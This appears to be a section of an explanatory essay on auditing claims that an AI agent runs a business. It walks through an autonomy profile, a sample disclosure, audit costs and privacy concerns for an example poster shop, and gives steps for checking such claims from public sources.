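Spero, in *Everything a filing needs, held ready*, offers 22,387 session transcripts and a journal of 33,081 entries as evidence for his recording studio. No judge could read all of that, so a random sample drawn by the judges would be stronger evidence than any selection by the entrant. In September XPRIZE named Lucas Martinic's Polyfork the winner. Since autonomy was only part of one criterion, the award doesn't show how much of Polyfork the AI ran.

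### The finished profile

The verdict on the November claim is "contradicted". The profile, with the grades and evidence tiers set out earlier, shows where the claim failed:

| Function | November | Autonomy | Evidence | Withdrawal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | By her own account, the owner decided to keep to posters | 1 | D | Not tested |
| Pricing | The agent made all 250 price changes | 4 | A | Continued |
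| Purchasing | The owner chose two orders and sent back most of a third | 1 | A | Failed when a paper was discontinued |
| Customers | The owner repaid one customer, and nine replies have no known writer | 3 | A | Mail continued, but refunds fell behind |
| Staff | The owner set her brother's hours and pay | 0 | A | Declared human work |
| Finance | The agent prepared the accounts, and the owner made the tax payment | 1 | A | Declared human work |
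| Legal acts | The owner signed the insurance renewal | 0 | A | Declared human work |
| Physical work | The brother printed, packed and posted the orders | 0 | A | Declared human work |

Purchasing's score fell from 2 in October to 1 because the audit found decisions the owner had made herself. The evidence tier is A for all the functions in the claim. For the whole profile it is D, the lowest mark in the column, because only the owner's word supports the strategy row.

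A profile also needs an expiry date. Hsu and colleagues give each bank agent's profile a period of validity and list the changes that void it sooner. For Fennel Prints, a reasonable period would be six months, ending early if the owner changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or raises the $100 limit.

The owner could publish this disclosure:

An AI agent at Fennel Prints sets prices, proposes purchases and answers customers. The owner approves purchases above $100 and handles staff, tax and contracts. Her brother prints, packs and posts every order. An auditor, paid by the owner, examined November, when the agent logged 4,000 decisions. People played an undeclared part in at least four of these decisions, which accounted for 31% of the money in purchases and refunds. The owner chose two purchases, sent back most of a third purchase and refunded a customer, and a freelancer spent five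 hours comparing suppliers. The auditor could not establish who wrote nine emails. The shop also ran without the owner's help in a test planned for 45 days, but it lasted only 31 days, until overdue refunds passed $1,000. These findings expire after six months, or sooner if the model, its tools or the approval limit changes.

This makes a duller advertisement than "AI runs this shop", but the owner can still truthfully say that AI sets every price.

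### Cost and privacy

A full audit is expensive for a small business. If the auditor needs 12 hours to match the records, 20 for the random sample, 8 for the sample by value, 8 to monitor the test and 6 to write the report, the audit takes 54 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, it costs $5,400, or 18% of one month's sales for a shop that takes in $30,000 a month. Matching the records and sampling by value would cost $2,000, and at Fennel Prints those two steps would have found everything that contradicted the claim. An owner who only sells posters may reasonably pay for just those two steps, or skip the audit and drop the slogan.

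Zhao's procedure is new, although its matching and sampling steps are much older and come from ordinary financial auditing. His worked example uses invented records, and he hasn't tested how often auditors who follow the procedure would reach the right verdict.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the records include customers' letters, bank details and messages between relatives. The auditor can limit the intrusion by working at the shop and reading staff messages only from the days around an unexplained item. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built encrypts each event separately, so an owner can give the auditor the keys to 300 events and keep the rest encrypted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the operator can make old personal content unreadable without invalidating the hash chain. If the operator does this before the audit, the auditor can confirm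 that the agent sent a reply but can't read it.

Narrow searches also make it easier to hide human input. An owner who knows that the auditor will read messages from only certain days can discuss a rescue on other days, or in person. The auditor should therefore state in the report which messages were not read.

### Checking from public sources

A reader with no access to the records can do a shorter version in an afternoon.

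1. Copy the claim word for word with its date, save the page, and rewrite it as a sentence that could be false.
2. List every public source and who first supplied its information.
3. Look for two records with different writers that cover the same event, such as a launch date and a company filing, or the operator's account of a delay and customers' reviews from that week. The outside signs of hidden labour belong in this step.
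4. Ask the operator to fill the gaps, including the hours people worked and any earlier attempts.
5. Grade each function, using "unknown" where necessary, and set a date to look again.

Running Unattended shows how far outside records can verify a venture's log. Tally's log for its second day lists three replies on the social network Bluesky and a new listing on a site for start-ups. Both sites keep their own dates, so a reader can check these events without relying on Tally, but the sites' records can't confirm who wrote the posts. A reader could therefore accept the activity as real but mark the owner's involvement in the posts as "unknown".
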